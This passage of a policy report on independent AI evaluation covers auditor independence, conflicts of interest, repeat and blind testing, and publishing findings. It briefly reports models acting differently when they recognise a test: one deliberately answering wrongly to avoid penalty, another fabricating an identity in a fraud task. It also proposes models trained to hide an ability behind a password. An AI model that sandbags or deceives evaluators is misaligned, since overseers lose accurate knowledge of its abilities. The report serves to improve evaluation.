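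3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

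Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. They could then compare reported and real pollution in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported 7 percent of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit, but in the repeat checks, 59 percent were. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, low enough for a plant to look legal but not so low as to raise suspicion.

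| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Auditors' compliance rate minus the repeat checks' rate, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported higher pollution under the new rules, so honest firms volunteering for the new system cannot explain the drop.

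About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants cut the most, presumably because the board kept its harshest penalties for them. Those penalties included cutting off water or electricity, which had happened to about a tenth of the plants at least once in the year before the experiment.

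The main limit of the experiment is that its four parts were introduced together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Pay for accuracy seems to have helped in the second year, but that evidence did not come from random assignment. False reporting also continued, though at a lower level. Roughly 30 percent of plants submitted no audit in a given year, but the rates were similar in both groups and adjusting for the missing audits changed the results little.

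The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would win business despite the repeat checks. Without the checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a bribe. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking the readings.

### What carries over to AI testing

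Central payment is the easiest measure to carry over, because a sponsor that funds the facility from its own budget already pays the operator centrally. The amount also matters, because an operator whose payment covers only a week of testing will stop after a week, even if it is independent.

Random assignment is harder to copy because there is only one public facility. A developer can't choose among public testers, but it could still hire a private firm and advertise whichever result was milder. Within the facility, the operator could assign teams at random and let no team test the same developer for more than two years. It would lose some knowledge of the developer's systems each time a team changed, but that seems acceptable.

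Repeat checks are useful in both emissions testing and AI testing, but a mismatch is harder to interpret in AI. Technicians who measure sulphur dioxide at the same chimney should get similar readings, whereas two competent AI teams may get quite different scores because one spent longer on its prompts. A gap between their scores therefore does not prove that either team was biased.

Paying teams for accuracy is the worst fit because it requires a trusted result to compare against. If the sponsor paid a team for matching a second team's score, both would have a reason to use the most predictable method and test no further, since neither would gain from finding a model ability the other had missed.

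Gujarat also had more testers and stronger legal powers than AI testing has. The researchers could draw on 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and a plant that refused an audit risked closure. AI has a handful of leading developers, few testers capable of judging them, and mostly voluntary access. The Gujarat results are strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt the findings, but much weaker evidence that an AI facility could get an 80 percent improvement by copying the remedy.

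A sponsor could copy the board's willingness to have its own system studied, though. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the board approved the changes and joined the study team, even though the study was likely to show that its audit system had failed.

### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would apply two of the Gujarat reforms, assignment and pooled payment, to private AI auditors. The memo objects that AI safety claims still rest on developers' own evaluations or on assessors whom developers select. It makes four recommendations:

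- Congress would create a federal clearinghouse with direct government oversight of AI audit firms.
- Firms would need accreditation, based on minimum standards.
- Developers would pay into a common fund through an opt-in industry fee, which would also help new audit firms enter the market.
- The clearinghouse would assign auditors to audits.

A developer with a new model to test would apply to the clearinghouse, which would look for an accredited firm with the right skills and no conflict of interest. The fund would pay the firm for the audit. The firm would have no reason to please the developer, because a mild finding could not win it the next job.

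The shortage of qualified testers is a serious objection to having a clearinghouse assign them. Suppose there are 12 accredited firms and four can run a dangerous cyber test. One already works for the developer and another has no free staff. The clearinghouse would have to choose between the remaining two, and the developer could guess which one half the time. Assignment would still help, because neither firm could get more work by being lenient.

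Assignment could also be slow. If the clearinghouse took two weeks to find a firm and check its conflicts of interest, that would be far longer than the two or three days Irregular usually takes to complete a test. The clearinghouse could avoid this delay by pairing each developer with a firm before a model was ready, and changing the pairs every year so that developers and testers did not become too comfortable with each other.

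The opt-in fee looks like the weakest part of the plan. If six developers each paid $5 million a year and two left after critical audits, the clearinghouse would lose a third of its income. It would then depend on developers much as the auditors do now. Developers could also join for the good publicity and leave before a difficult audit. A compulsory levy would be safer, but the memo presumably proposes an opt-in fee because it would be easier to pass.

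The Federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. A federal clearinghouse could be exposed too, and an official who controlled the assignments could send a favoured company to a lenient auditor. Assigning auditors by public lottery among the eligible firms would make this harder.

Other proposals give industry a larger role. Thomas (2026) wants a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates US stockbrokers under federal supervision. Google has adopted a version of the idea. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* would separate writing safety standards from evaluation, and fund the standards only with money from outside the industry. That separation makes sense because a developer that could influence the definition of "safe" would have less need to influence the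 tester.

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for organisations that verify AI safety and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. An early draft of the registry bill also let people report misconduct by a registered auditor. A registry makes bad auditors easier to identify, but, like the certification of auditors in Gujarat, it does not change who chooses or pays them.

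The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Accreditation could have that effect if a developer used an accredited firm's narrow audit as proof that its model was safe in general.

The clearinghouse would be better than letting developers pick their auditors. But it is designed mainly for a market of private firms, and it would not replace a public facility for tests that are too secret or dangerous for most of those firms to run.

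### Epoch AI's undisclosed funder

A nonprofit tester can have the same problem. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, announced a hard mathematics test called FrontierMath in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had scored about 25 percent on it, up from a previous best of 2 percent. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the test.

The complaint came from a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, which noted that the first four versions of Epoch's paper had not mentioned OpenAI's support. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* relayed the post's claim that the more than 60 mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure (Fortune, 2025).

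In its fuller reply, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI conceded that it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It had asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch also conceded that it had always been free under the contract to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to the solutions, except those to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing.

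Epoch pointed out in its defence that a test of this size is expensive and that it had approached several possible funders. Epoch was allowed to test any company's model on the problems and publish the results. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated or that Epoch favoured it. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the score was accurate but that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the reserved problems (The Decoder). Until a tester can run such a check, it has to trust its funder about the result it is supposed to verify.

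Earlier disclosure would have been fairer to the mathematicians, but OpenAI would still have had the answers. A testing facility should therefore own its test questions and keep the answers from every developer. It should also disclose its ties in each report. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of how testers report their work, found that most evaluation reports left out conflicts of interest and what access the testers had to the model.

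### When AISI lost access to new models

Developers cannot threaten AISI's budget because it is a government body, but AISI depends on them for early access to models. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. This was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to expand access.

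On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and gave another reason: "Because they're American companies." A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

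According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days before the report. AISI could presumably still test the public versions, but those have their safeguards on, and testing after release is too late to affect the launch.

The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, and Reuters relayed the report in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days of interruption from the Politico report. For Anthropic's models the interruption had lasted at least a month, since Mythos 5.1 came before that report.

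The practical harm may have been small, partly because AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber tests for most of that time. The stated reasons don't suggest that either developer was punishing AISI for an unwelcome finding. But a foreign government had cut off a well-funded public tester by making a request to two companies, and AISI had no legal means of objecting.

### Voluntary access or a legal duty

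Voluntary access can start within weeks, and a willing developer may lend engineers, explain odd results and share versions of a model that a law would not have covered. It also lets a new facility learn what access it needs before legislators set the requirements.

The main drawback of relying on developers to grant model access voluntarily is that it puts pressure on how evaluators word their findings. Suppose an evaluator must decide whether a model gives "substantial help" or "some help" with making a toxin, and the evidence could support either. If the developer has another model due in March and the facility has no right to see it, she may choose the milder wording without intending to be dishonest.

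A legal duty to provide access would remove much of that pressure, but a resentful developer could obey it narrowly. It might deliver the model the night before release, with its safeguards on and nobody available to answer questions. The law should therefore specify which version the developer must provide, how much technical help it must give and when access must begin. Twenty working days before release would be a reasonable starting point. The law should also cover powerful models that a developer uses only internally, as well as major updates, since both could otherwise go untested.

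Jurisdiction is a bigger problem for Britain than for the United States. Parliament could require companies to have their models tested before selling them in Britain. If the White House then told an American company to withhold its model from the testers, the company would have to defy one of the two governments or stay out of the British market. A US facility would not have this problem with American developers, although it would with Chinese ones.

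A facility whose findings can delay a release should have a legal right to access the models. Voluntary access is adequate for research and for the first year or two, provided refusals are public. If a developer withholds a model, delivers it late or limits the tests, the facility should announce this within five working days. Developers care about their reputations, so these announcements would give them some reason to cooperate before a law passed.

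### Draft rules for the facility

The standard FFRDC limits on outside work do not address most of these conflicts, so the contract needs its own rules. The periods and amounts below are judgements that a sponsor could reasonably change.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Funding | The sponsor pays from public money, in budgets of at least three years. If developers pay a levy, the law sets the amount and no developer can opt out. |
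| Gifts of computing | A developer may provide free computing to run its own model during a test. Staff may use it only for that test, and the facility publishes its value. The facility refuses all other gifts from developers. |
| Outside work | The operator does no paid work for a developer during the contract or for two years afterwards. Its staff do no consulting for developers. |
| Shares | Evaluators, managers who approve findings, and their households own no shares or options in any leading AI developer. Broad index funds are allowed. |
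| Leaving for a developer | Staff report job talks within one working day and stop work on that developer's models and its rivals'. Anyone who led or approved a finding waits 12 months before joining the developer concerned. |
| Arriving from a developer | New staff do not test a former employer's models for two years. |
| Comments on drafts | The developer has five working days to comment in writing. It has no veto, and the facility publishes the comments and any changes that result. |
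| Disclosure | The first page of each report lists who paid for the test, who owns the questions, what access the team had, and any conflict or exception. |

Somebody has to pay to run the model, and the rule on computing allows for this. If METR had paid for its access during the OpenAI review, the money would have gone to the company under investigation. Free access for one test creates little dependence, but if a facility with $3 million of its own computing accepted another $1 million in general credits, the donor could later take away a quarter of its capacity.

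Suppliers need similar limits. A company that writes test questions for the facility should not sell related training data or advice to developers. A strict rule could exclude some of the best suppliers, because many serve both government and industry. The sponsor could allow an exception if the supplier kept separate staff for the government work and did not see the final results before publication.

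The ban on shares covers those in a developer's rivals because an evaluator with shares in one company could profit from a harsh finding about another. The ban will be awkward for recruits from privately held companies, who often cannot sell their shares when they like. They could start in a job that does not involve judging models, such as building the test network, and move to evaluation once they have sold their shares.

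The 12-month wait is the rule most likely to deter people from working at the facility. The facility could reduce this effect by paying leavers half their salary while they wait. If five people on $200,000 left for developers each year, this would cost $500,000 a year, or less than 2 percent of a $30 million budget. The law that creates the facility should contain the rule, because California, where several leading developers are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop people from taking a new job.

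Developers should see drafts, because they sometimes know things the testers do not. A developer might point out that the team had used an outdated version of the model, or that a paragraph would help an attacker. It might also ask the facility to replace "substantial help" with "limited help". The lead evaluator should consider all of these comments, but only new evidence should change a conclusion. Developers should send comments to the lead evaluator in writing and never telephone the director with them. If the developer misses the deadline, the report should go ahead without its comments.

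Someone also has to decide cases that the rules do not cover. One idea in NTIA's *Financial Assurance*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, is an audit oversight board that could settle conflicts of interest. At a testing facility, the outside board that oversees the sponsor could do this job. It should publish every exception it grants, with the reason and an end date, and check the staff's declarations once a year.

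## Checking the operator's results by repeat and blind testing

An operator that takes no money from developers can still get a result wrong. Its staff may honestly report a dangerous model as harmless because they never found the prompt that would have revealed its dangerous ability. To find such errors, the sponsor must have someone else repeat some of the tests, and must also give the operator some tests whose answers the sponsor already knows.

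### How an honest test goes wrong

One cause is weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to draw out a model's best performance. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs of AI agents' test runs. They also reviewed other studies, in which supplying a missing tool often raised performance by more than 10 percent.

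A larger text allowance does not always improve a model's results, though. In a joint test by public institutes from eight countries and the European Commission, three of the institutes ran two openly available models on two sets of hacking tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model used up its text allowance in about 81 percent of its failures on the harder set, yet doubling the allowance produced almost no extra successes. Kirgis and colleagues cite another study in which hacking agents kept improving as their allowance grew many times over. A facility therefore has to find out for each new model when a larger allowance stops helping.

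Elicitation can also inflate a score. If a team adjusts its prompts on the same questions it uses for the final score, the prompts may work well only on those questions. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten public testing bodies, treats this as one of the most common and serious mistakes. It suggests trying out ideas on two to five questions, tuning on 70 to 80 percent of the set, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score. Nobody should look at the final questions during tuning.

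A model's training data may also have included the test questions, in which case its score partly measures memory. A model with internet access can also look up answers during the test. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases of hacking agents that found the answers in online blogs and web-browsing agents that opened the published dataset they were being tested on.

Broken tasks usually push scores down. The instructions for one task in the joint test referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, both models failed all ten attempts, at least partly because the test machine could not download a file that an ordinary web browser could reach. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's. A more capable model could probably have worked around most of these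 faults, so the percentages do not show how many failures the faults caused.

Grading can also introduce errors. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in one test understated a model's performance by 16 percent. In the joint test, two AI models graded how safely agents behaved in fraud and privacy tasks. One model's grades differed from those of human graders on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's differed on 23 to 41 percent. Both models usually graded more leniently than the humans, so a facility that relied on them alone would have overstated the agents' safety.

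Too few runs can hide an ability. In July 2026, AISI and CAISSI, then called CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If its true success rate is 10 percent, a single attempt would have a 90 percent chance of missing the ability. Five attempts would have a 59 percent chance of missing it, and ten would have a 35 percent chance. The same problem affects easier tasks. On the easier hacking set in the joint test, about half of the tasks had both successes and failures across ten attempts by the same model.

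Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In one of the joint test's fraud tasks, an agent made up a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, then added that people should use such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if it had thought the application was real. Recognising a test can also lower a model's score. Kirgis and colleagues quote OpenAI's o3 model reasoning that it should answer some physics questions wrongly because it would be penalised for doing too well. In its guidance, the International Network asks testers to report such remarks, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

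### The soil samples at Hunters Point

Some wrong results are deliberate. Hunters Point is a former naval shipyard in San Francisco, contaminated partly by radiological experiments. The Navy hired the engineering firm Tetra Tech to clean up the radioactive soil and take samples to show whether each area was safe. According to the NRC (2016), from late 2011 to summer 2012 two workers who were supposed to sample Parcel C took soil from places they thought were cleaner and filled in the paperwork as if they had done the job.

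The Navy says its normal review procedures found discrepancies in the data (U.S. Navy, 2018). Emails released by the NRC (2014) show that Tetra Tech told the regulator about a possible problem in November 2012. An NRC inspector had visited the site in January of that year, while the workers were falsifying samples, and found no violations. The inspections covered procedures, records, interviews and some observation of work, which can miss falsification when the false records look genuine.

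After the Navy raised the problem, Tetra Tech investigated itself and found suspicious samples from 12 more survey units, the blocks of land that it sampled and cleared one at a time. Former workers described a much bigger problem. One of them, Anthony Smith, told NBC Bay Area in 2016 that his supervisors had ordered him to swap potentially contaminated samples for clean ones. Tetra Tech said it stood by its later work and offered to pay for independent retesting.

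In 2017, the Navy and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each reviewed the data from two parcels, which contained about 40 percent of the soil units Tetra Tech had worked on (EPA, 2017). The San Francisco Bay View reported in *Radiation problems multiply for San Francisco’s Hunters Point* that the Navy proposed resampling 15 percent of one parcel and 49 percent of the other, while the EPA found 90 and 97 percent suspect. The Navy explained that it had counted only signs of falsification, whereas the EPA had also counted problems such as poor quality control. The two agencies agreed that all of Tetra Tech's radiological work areas needed retesting.

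Money may help explain the falsification. Employees said Tetra Tech's approach changed in 2011, when its contract switched from time and materials to a fixed price (San Francisco Bay View's *2020 hindsight on dirty deeds done dirt cheap at Hunters Point*). Under a fixed price, the firm gained by finishing sooner. But the falsification seems to have continued mainly because those responsible for checking the work relied on the firm's records. As late as 2015, the EPA and a California regulator agreed that several parcels were fit to hand over to the city, according to the campaign group PEER. A later review found signs of falsification or other flaws in nearly all the samples from those parcels.

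The NRC proposed a fine of $7,000, and two supervisors each received eight months in prison. In August 2026, a federal judge ordered Tetra Tech to pay $57 million under a settlement, including nearly $12 million for seven former workers who had reported the fraud (Mission Local, 2026). The cleanup may take another decade.

### The Geological Survey laboratory in Colorado

A problem lasted longer at a government laboratory with government staff, the US Geological Survey's energy geochemistry laboratory in Lakewood, Colorado. In 2016, the Interior Department's Inspector General reported that staff in the section that measured metals and other inorganic substances had manipulated data in two separate episodes, one from 1996 to 2008 and the other from 2008 to 2014. The second episode affected 24 research projects that had cost about $108 million. The Survey discovered it in late 2014 and later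 closed the section.

The scientists who used the laboratory's results mostly saw finished numbers. When the numbers looked plausible, the scientists had little reason to ask for the original instrument readings. This probably helped the manipulation to last.

The two cases call for different checks. At Hunters Point, the fraud happened when workers collected the soil, so the analysis could have been accurate. Detecting the fraud required someone to take another sample from the same spot. In Colorado, the falsification happened during the analysis, so a sample with known contents could have exposed it.

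### Samples with a known answer

The EPA checks the private laboratories that analyse soil and water from contaminated sites by sending them samples containing pollutants in amounts that the agency knows and the laboratories do not. For example, if a sample contains 50 micrograms of lead per litre and the agency accepts results from 40 to 60, it can send a laboratory that reports 20 less work, or none, until the laboratory finds the cause of the error.

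In a single-blind test, the laboratory knows it is analysing a test sample but does not know the right answer. Its best chemist may then do the work with unusual care. In a double-blind test, the sample arrives among ordinary ones with an ordinary label, so the result shows how the laboratory normally performs. Double-blind tests are more informative but harder to arrange, because the sample, its container and its paperwork all have to look routine.

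### A model with a planted ability

For an AI testing facility, the closest equivalent is a model that the sponsor has given a known ability. The sponsor's engineers could train an openly available model to decode messages in a cipher they invented. They could then train it to fail when a user asks casually but succeed when the prompt includes two worked examples. Researchers have already made models that hide an ability until the prompt contains a password.

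The engineers would measure the model themselves and find, say, that it can decode 80 of 100 messages. The operator's team would then receive the model under a code name and report what it could do. A score of 75 would suggest the team had worked hard enough, while a score of 20 would mean the team had missed most of the ability and might be missing dangerous abilities in real models too. The sponsor should sometimes send a second model without the ability, to catch a team that raises false alarms.

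The ability a sponsor teaches a model in order to check its testers has to be harmless. Teaching the model to make a toxin, for example, would create the danger the testing is meant to measure.

A double-blind version would be difficult because leading models come from a few developers, and staff would soon notice that a new model from an unknown source was much weaker. A developer could help by delivering the planted model through its usual connection, as one of several early versions. If no developer agreed, a single-blind test would still be worth running because it would show whether the team can find a hidden ability when it knows someone is checking.

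A planted ability may also be easier to bring out than one the model learned in ordinary training. The sponsor would therefore learn more from a failure than from a success.

### Test questions that nobody outside has seen

Hidden questions offer another check, mainly against models that were exposed to the test beforehand. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme with a sequestered testbed, meaning that it keeps the test data from the people who build the models.

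NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes two kinds of participant. Data providers supply a dataset that nobody else can get and a useful task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests on the hidden data. NIST publishes each eligible model's name and score, with a measure of uncertainty. Data providers learn how well leading models handle their task, and model providers learn how they compare with rivals on questions that no model has trained on.

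The programme is voluntary and still small. It started with results from one model and three tests, listed in NIST's *AITE Overview*. The tests consist of 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons), 10,000 on reading images of genetic variants, and 3,000 on spotting public safety emergencies. None tests for a dangerous ability, and NIST warns in its *FAQs* against assuming that a model will perform similarly on new tasks.

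The sponsor of an AI testing facility could copy the design on a smaller scale, for example by commissioning 200 chemistry questions, giving a random 100 to the operator and keeping the rest. If a model answers 80 of the operator's questions correctly but only 60 of the sponsor's, the gap is unlikely to be chance. The model may have seen the operator's questions, or the operator's team may have fitted its prompts to them too closely.

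If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer could read the hidden questions sent to it. The facility should run the model on its own machines for this test where it can. Otherwise, the developer should agree in writing not to keep the questions, and the sponsor should replace them after a few uses. NIST protects its data as controlled unclassified information, which would not be enough for classified chemistry questions.

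### How many results to repeat

The most direct check is for a second team to repeat some of the operator's work. If a share p of the results is faulty and the second team repeats n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one faulty result is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula starts with the chance of catching no faults. If 5 percent of results are faulty, each repeat has a 95 percent chance of checking a sound one. The chance that all 59 repeats check sound results is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5 percent. The second team therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fault.

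This assumes that the second team always recognises a faulty result when it repeats one. If the team recognises it with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ. If d is one half, 59 repeats give only a 78 percent chance of finding a fault, and the sponsor would need 119 to get back to 95 percent.

| Share of results that are faulty | Repeats for a 95% chance, if every repeat exposes the fault | Repeats for a 95% chance, if half do |
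|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 20% | 14 | 29 |

If both teams share the same blind spot, d is zero and no number of repeats will help. A second team that reruns the first team's code will open the same misnamed file and get the same failure. The sponsor still needs some exact reruns, which take few resources and can catch lucky runs, copying errors and invented data. To catch weak elicitation or a broken task, it also needs some repeats in which the second team starts again from the question and the model and writes its own prompts.

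The formula also assumes that the results to be repeated are chosen at random and that the operator cannot predict which they will be. The sponsor should draw the sample only after the operator has filed its results. If the operator chooses which tests to repeat, or knows in advance which they will be, it can take special care over them.

A small facility may not produce 59 risk findings in a year. Suppose it produces 50, of which two are wrong. Repeating ten of them, the same 20 percent rate as the repeat checks in Gujarat, would give only a 36 percent chance of catching at least one of the errors. The sponsor would have to repeat 39 to reach 95 percent. If each full repeat cost $150,000, ten would take 5 percent of a $30 million budget and 39 would take nearly 20 percent.

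The second team could instead repeat individual tasks, since one evaluation may contain hundreds. Repeating 59 tasks from a single evaluation would probably reveal whether at least 5 percent of that evaluation's tasks were broken, but it would reveal little about the other 49 evaluations. Some faults, such as testing the wrong version of a model, affect every task in an evaluation.

A reasonable plan for a facility of this size would be ten full repeats a year, chosen at random, plus smaller checks of tasks in every evaluation. The sponsor should also order a full repeat whenever a finding would clear a model that came close to a danger threshold. It should exclude these extra repeats from any estimate of the operator's overall error rate, because it did not choose them at random.

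Planted models partly make up for the weakness of random repeats. If the team's usual methods miss a hidden ability half the time, four planted models a year give a 94 percent chance of seeing at least one miss. Planted models are good at revealing a general weakness in how the team tests, while random repeats are better at finding occasional mistakes.

The sponsor also has to decide in advance how large a difference between two teams needs an explanation. Suppose one team's model answers 62 of 100 questions and the other's answers 54 of a different 100 of the same difficulty. Chance alone would often produce a gap of eight points, and only a gap of more than about 14 would be unusual. If the gap is larger than that, the teams should compare logs to find the cause. The EPA and the Navy disagreed at Hunters Point largely because they counted different things as faults, and two testing teams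 could easily differ in the same way.

### Lessons from joint testing

The institutes in the joint test cared more about learning how to test AI agents than about how the models scored. For the hacking tasks, they agreed to start with ten attempts per task and the same tools and text allowance. Each institute then changed one thing at a time, such as the prompt, the tools or the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

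Most of these changes made little difference. Removing one of the tools or altering the prompt had no significant effect. The choice of test mattered most. Temperature affected the two models differently. As it rose from 0.55 to 1.15 on the easier tasks, one model tried many more approaches, but its average score fell by about 39 percent. A facility that copied its settings from the last model it tested could therefore underrate the next one. Seah and colleagues recommend choosing each model's settings with a quick trial on a few tasks.

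They also found that the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so running ten attempts added little precision. This finding applies to average scores, but a sponsor that wants to know whether a model can ever complete a dangerous task has good reason to run more attempts, as the Kimi K3 result suggests.

The evidence from the fraud and privacy tasks was weaker. The institutes ran each model once in each language on 156 tasks, so a difference of two percentage points was about three tasks. Human graders sometimes disagreed about whether an action, such as sending a patient's personal data to a doctor, was harmful. The institutes concluded that graders should agree on how to judge such cases before they start grading. They had also learned from an earlier joint test to keep the AI graders' verdicts off the main sheet that the humans filled in, so that the humans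 would form their own view.

One report had more than 50 contributors and still contained a simple error. Its analysis finds that higher temperatures hurt the model it calls E and left Model F largely unaffected, but its closing summary swaps the two. The detailed figures support the analysis, so someone who had read only the summary would have tuned the wrong model.

Joint testing does not replace an independent repeat, because two institutes that plan a test together and use the same tasks can make the same mistake. But it does build a group of teams that know each other's methods and could repeat each other's tests. A sponsor with only one facility will need such partners, because its own few engineers could not manage ten full repeats a year.

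### What a risk finding should record

A second team can repeat a test only if the first team wrote down what it did. The International Network's guidance covers most of what the record should include, and the table adds a few items for dangerous tests.

| What to record | Why a second team needs it |
|---|---|
| The question, and the score that would count as dangerous | A team that chooses the threshold afterwards can make almost any result look safe |
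| The exact model version, who hosted it and which safeguards were on | Different hosts can run the same model with different abilities |
| The version of the test code, with all prompts, tools and settings | A small change can raise or lower the score |
| Which questions the team used for tuning and which for the final score | Mixing them inflates the result |
| The number of attempts, the method of combining them and the margin of error | "Solved once in ten attempts" and "solved 10 percent of tasks" are different findings |
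| The limits on time and text, and how often the model reached them | The model might have succeeded with more |
| Complete logs for the model and for any AI grader | A score does not show whether the model cheated, refused or met a broken task |
| What the team tried and abandoned | A second team can judge how hard the first one looked |
| Faulty tasks, and any results left out | Leaving out failures can change the finding |
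| Signs that the model recognised the test | Its behaviour may differ in real use |
| The people or models used for comparison | A score means little without a baseline |

The team should analyze the logs itself before it reports anything. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a 2026 guide, treats log analysis as quality control and shows how to build a scanner for refusals, which the team might otherwise count as ordinary failures.

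The joint assessment of Kimi K3 states its limits clearly. It gives the number of attempts and the text allowance, and notes that the testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models used for comparison. It also notes that the simulated network had no defenders, and that the model's overall hacking score was less certain than the others because it came from a single set of 41 tasks.

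The facility cannot publish the complete record because it would include dangerous questions and prompts that defeat safeguards. Canada's AI safety institute recommends being as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods while withholding such details, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The sponsor should hold the full version, and cleared staff on the second team should be able to read it.

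The developer should keep the tested version of the model available for at least a year, because a repeat on an updated model would be a different test. Even with the same version and settings, a model's answers can vary from run to run, so a repeat should match the first result within its margin of error, but its individual answers need not be the same.

Once a year, the sponsor should give the complete record of one test to engineers who had no part in it and ask them to repeat the test without contacting the original team. Every question they have to ask points to something missing from the record.

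## Publishing findings when the sponsor objects

Careful checking achieves little if nobody outside the government learns the result. A developer that dislikes a finding can complain, withhold its next model or hire a more lenient tester. The sponsor has more power, because it sets the facility's budget, can remove its leaders and can classify its findings. It may also be promoting the industry. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US testing centre in June 2025, he said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

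CAISI has little protection against its sponsor. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, ABC News reports. No law sets out its duties, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so the administration can change them without asking Congress. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. Khanna, a Democratic congressman, noted in a letter to Lutnick that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Burns's former employer, Anthropic (Khanna 2026).

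A sponsor can mislead the public by blocking some reports, even if every published report is accurate. Suppose a facility tests 20 models and finds five dangerous. If the sponsor blocks the reports on four of those five, the public sees 16 reports, only one of which describes a dangerous model. The published rate of dangerous models is then about 6 percent, while the true rate is 25 percent.

Weapons testing has the same problem. Congress put the Pentagon's independent testing office in charge of live-fire tests in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) recounts this history and reports that the Pentagon was ending the office's public reports.

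### From the June order to the August framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three departments 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the hacking abilities of AI models. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

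The order describes this as voluntary and rules out a licensing requirement. It lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not require them to tell the public or Congress anything. Earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

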